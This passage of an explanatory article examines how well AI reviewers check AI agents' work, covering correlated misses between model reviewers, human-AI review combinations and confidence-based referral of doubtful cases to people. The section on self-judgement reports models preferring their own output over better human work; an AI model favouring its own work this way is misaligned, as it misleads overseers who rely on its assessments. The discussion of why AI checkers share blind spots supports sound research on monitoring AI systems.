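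*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) describes the same problem in reviews of short, self-contained functions. When LLM reviewers had to explain their verdict and propose a fix, they rejected enough correct code that about 12% of their rejections would be wrong if 30% of the functions were defective, and 35% would be wrong if only 10% were. Reviewers raised fewer false alarms when they gave only a verdict, but a rejection without an explanation or fix is less useful to the developer.

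### Why two checks can miss the same error

If one AI reviewer misses too many errors, adding a second helps only if it catches some that the first misses. Suppose each reviewer misses 20% of errors. If their misses are independent, 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of errors get past both. If they miss exactly the same errors, 20% still get through, and the second review adds cost and false confidence without catching anything more.

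Most pairs will fall somewhere in between. For two reviewers with the same miss rate m, the share of errors that both miss is

m² + ρ × m × (1 − m),

where ρ is the correlation between their misses, from 0 for independent reviewers to 1 for reviewers that always fail together. With m = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5, they miss 12%, three times as much as independent reviewers would.

The experiment by Shen and colleagues allows the same calculation for two real reviewers. Opus at medium effort missed 26 of the 55 wrong changes, and Haiku at high effort missed 28. If their misses had been independent, about 13 changes would have got past both. In fact 21 did, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.57. Adding Haiku to Opus would therefore have caught only five more wrong changes, and it would have raised some extra false alarms.

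Some of this overlap would probably appear with any two reviewers, including people, because some errors are hard for everyone to spot. In other cases, both models may have been right to accept the change. But both models come from the same company and may share gaps in what they learned.

Repeating a review with the same model adds even less. Shen and colleagues had Opus review 20 of the changes again at high effort, and it gave the same verdict every time. When reviewers in the study of short functions rechecked correct programs they had rejected, they rejected them again in 139 of 167 cases.

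Using a different company's model helps, but apparently not enough to make the checks independent. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) compared how 15 models from five families judged the same claims. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors but did not remove their shared blind spot. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two kinds of AI judge, and more expensive versions had the same problem.

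AI models also share errors outside software. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three older models from different companies answered 568 forecasting questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3, according to an earlier study that the paper cites. The correlation could well be lower for review, because some forecasting errors come from events that surprise everybody. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns that a GPT model grading clinical text written by another GPT model may give high marks to errors that neither can recognise.

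A checker is more independent of the agent if it uses different evidence. Suppose the analyst's agent assumes that every price is in dollars. A second model that reads the same invoices may make the same assumption. Comparing each supplier's total with the payments in the company's bank account would expose the mistake, and ordinary software can do that. StrongDM applies the same principle by using scenarios to test what the program does, instead of relying on the agent's own tests.

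Wang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after tracing 95 failed agent runs. They judged that most of the errors could have been caught by controls such as an independent judge that read the ignored evidence, or a fresh check of the agent's beliefs against the outside world. Something did flag a problem in 31% of the runs, but the response never removed the error. An AI checker therefore needs the power to stop the work or send it to somebody who can.

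### When a model judges its own work

An agent that reviews its own output may also favour it over something better. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Epoch AI (2026) gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. The models preferred their own output to better work by people.

This matters most when a model has to choose between versions. If the analyst corrects part of the spreadsheet and asks the agent which version is right, the agent may choose its own. This might be because it recognises its own style, or because it repeats the mistake that produced the error. Hiding who wrote each version could help with the first cause but not the second, so it makes sense to use a different model and give it access to the invoices.

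### Do people and AI check better together?

The largest review of the evidence gives reasons for caution about combining an AI, which never tires, with a person who knows the context. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23, 95% CI −0.39 to −0.07), though it usually beat people alone.

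Combinations of people and AI performed worse on tasks that involved making a decision, as review does, and did significantly better on tasks that involved creating something. Adding the AI improved the result when people were better at the task, but adding people to a better-performing AI made the result worse. A plausible reason is that a person with the final say can overrule the AI when it is right as well as when it is wrong.

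The experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, before today's agents existed, and the review was not designed to study people who approve an agent's finished work. Later evidence on agents is mostly indirect. In Anthropic's test, blocking every command that either the testers or the checker rejected would have stopped only a few more dangerous commands than the checker did alone. Combining decisions this way can never catch fewer than the checker alone. In most workplaces, however, the person sees the AI's verdict and can override it, so the two together could catch fewer than the AI would alone.

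*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that reviewers with AI help reported a greater number of minor problems, but not of serious ones. Most of the developers Newman and colleagues surveyed thought AI had improved their reviews. Both findings can be true if developers judge a review by how many problems it finds.

### Sending only the doubtful cases to people

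People and AI can also divide the cases between them. In selective referral, the system accepts work when the agent seems likely to be right and sends the rest to a person. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky found in a fact-checking experiment that a policy of this kind worked best. Selective referral saves effort only if something reliably separates the doubtful cases from the safe ones.

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, measure how well different agents support this. Their method, READY, asks how many cases people have to review before an agent and its reviewers together reach a chosen level of reliability:

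reliability = share accepted × accuracy of accepted cases + share reviewed × accuracy after review.

The researchers, most of them at Scale AI, tested 16 systems on 750 clinical audits. One question was whether an intensive-care patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent stated how confident it was in its answer, and cases below a confidence threshold went to a person. The researchers chose the threshold using half of the cases and tested it on the other half.

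Two of the systems, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, had almost the same accuracy without review, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To qualify for a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of its cases, but Sonnet 5 needed only 29.6%. The paper's figures imply the following split of the 375 test cases:

| | GPT-5.4 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases sent to a person | 147 | 111 |
| Cases accepted without review | 228 | 264 |
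| Errors among the accepted cases | 50 | 43 |
| Estimated reliability with review | 82.8% | 85.6% |

Sonnet 5 did better because its confidence predicted its errors better. Across all 16 systems, accuracy was almost unrelated to how well confidence predicted errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence levels, and it could meet the target only by sending every case to a person.

Both reliability estimates are above 76% because the researchers left a safety margin and required 95% confidence that the target was met. They also chose these two systems as an illustration, so the gap between them isn't typical. Other comparisons at a single target can mislead too, because a system that reports only a few confidence levels may have to send far more cases for review than the target requires.

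The more serious limitation is that no people took part in the review. The researchers assumed that 90% of the cases sent to a person would end up correct. If Sonnet 5 was about as accurate on the test half as on the other half, it had already got roughly 46% of its referred cases right. To reach 90%, reviewers would have to correct about four fifths of its errors without changing any correct answers to wrong ones. Few reviewers in other experiments came close to that, although clinicians working on a few difficult cases might do better. If only 70% of the referred cases ended up correct, Sonnet 5 would still qualify, but GPT-5.4 would not.

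A target of 76% is also modest for medical work. At a target of 85%, every system had to send more than 90% of its cases to people.

### What is left for people

Even a perfect AI checker would need to know what the work was supposed to achieve. Shen and colleagues had the official solution to every problem, strict tests and written rules for labelling, yet they still changed 11 of their 90 labels after collecting the data. In most of these cases, the question was whether the request had called for what the test checked. More computing power won't help if nobody has decided what the request requires. The analyst has to say whether a price rise caused only by the exchange rate should count. If she gets that wrong, the agent and its checker may both follow her instructions exactly and still produce a useless report.

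Somebody also has to test the AI checker. An employer can do this by planting errors in the work it reviews, as with human reviewers, but should also include correct work to count false alarms.

With selective referral, people also need to review some of the work that the system accepted. Otherwise they never see the cases in which the agent was confident but wrong. In the clinical test, 43 of the 264 answers that Sonnet 5 would have delivered without review were wrong. Someone who reviewed 20 of those 264 at random would have about a 97% chance of finding at least one error if they recognised every error they saw, or about 87% if they recognised 60% of them. They would have to take a new sample whenever the agent or the AI checker changed. Chatrath and colleagues likewise require a new test after any material change to an agent.
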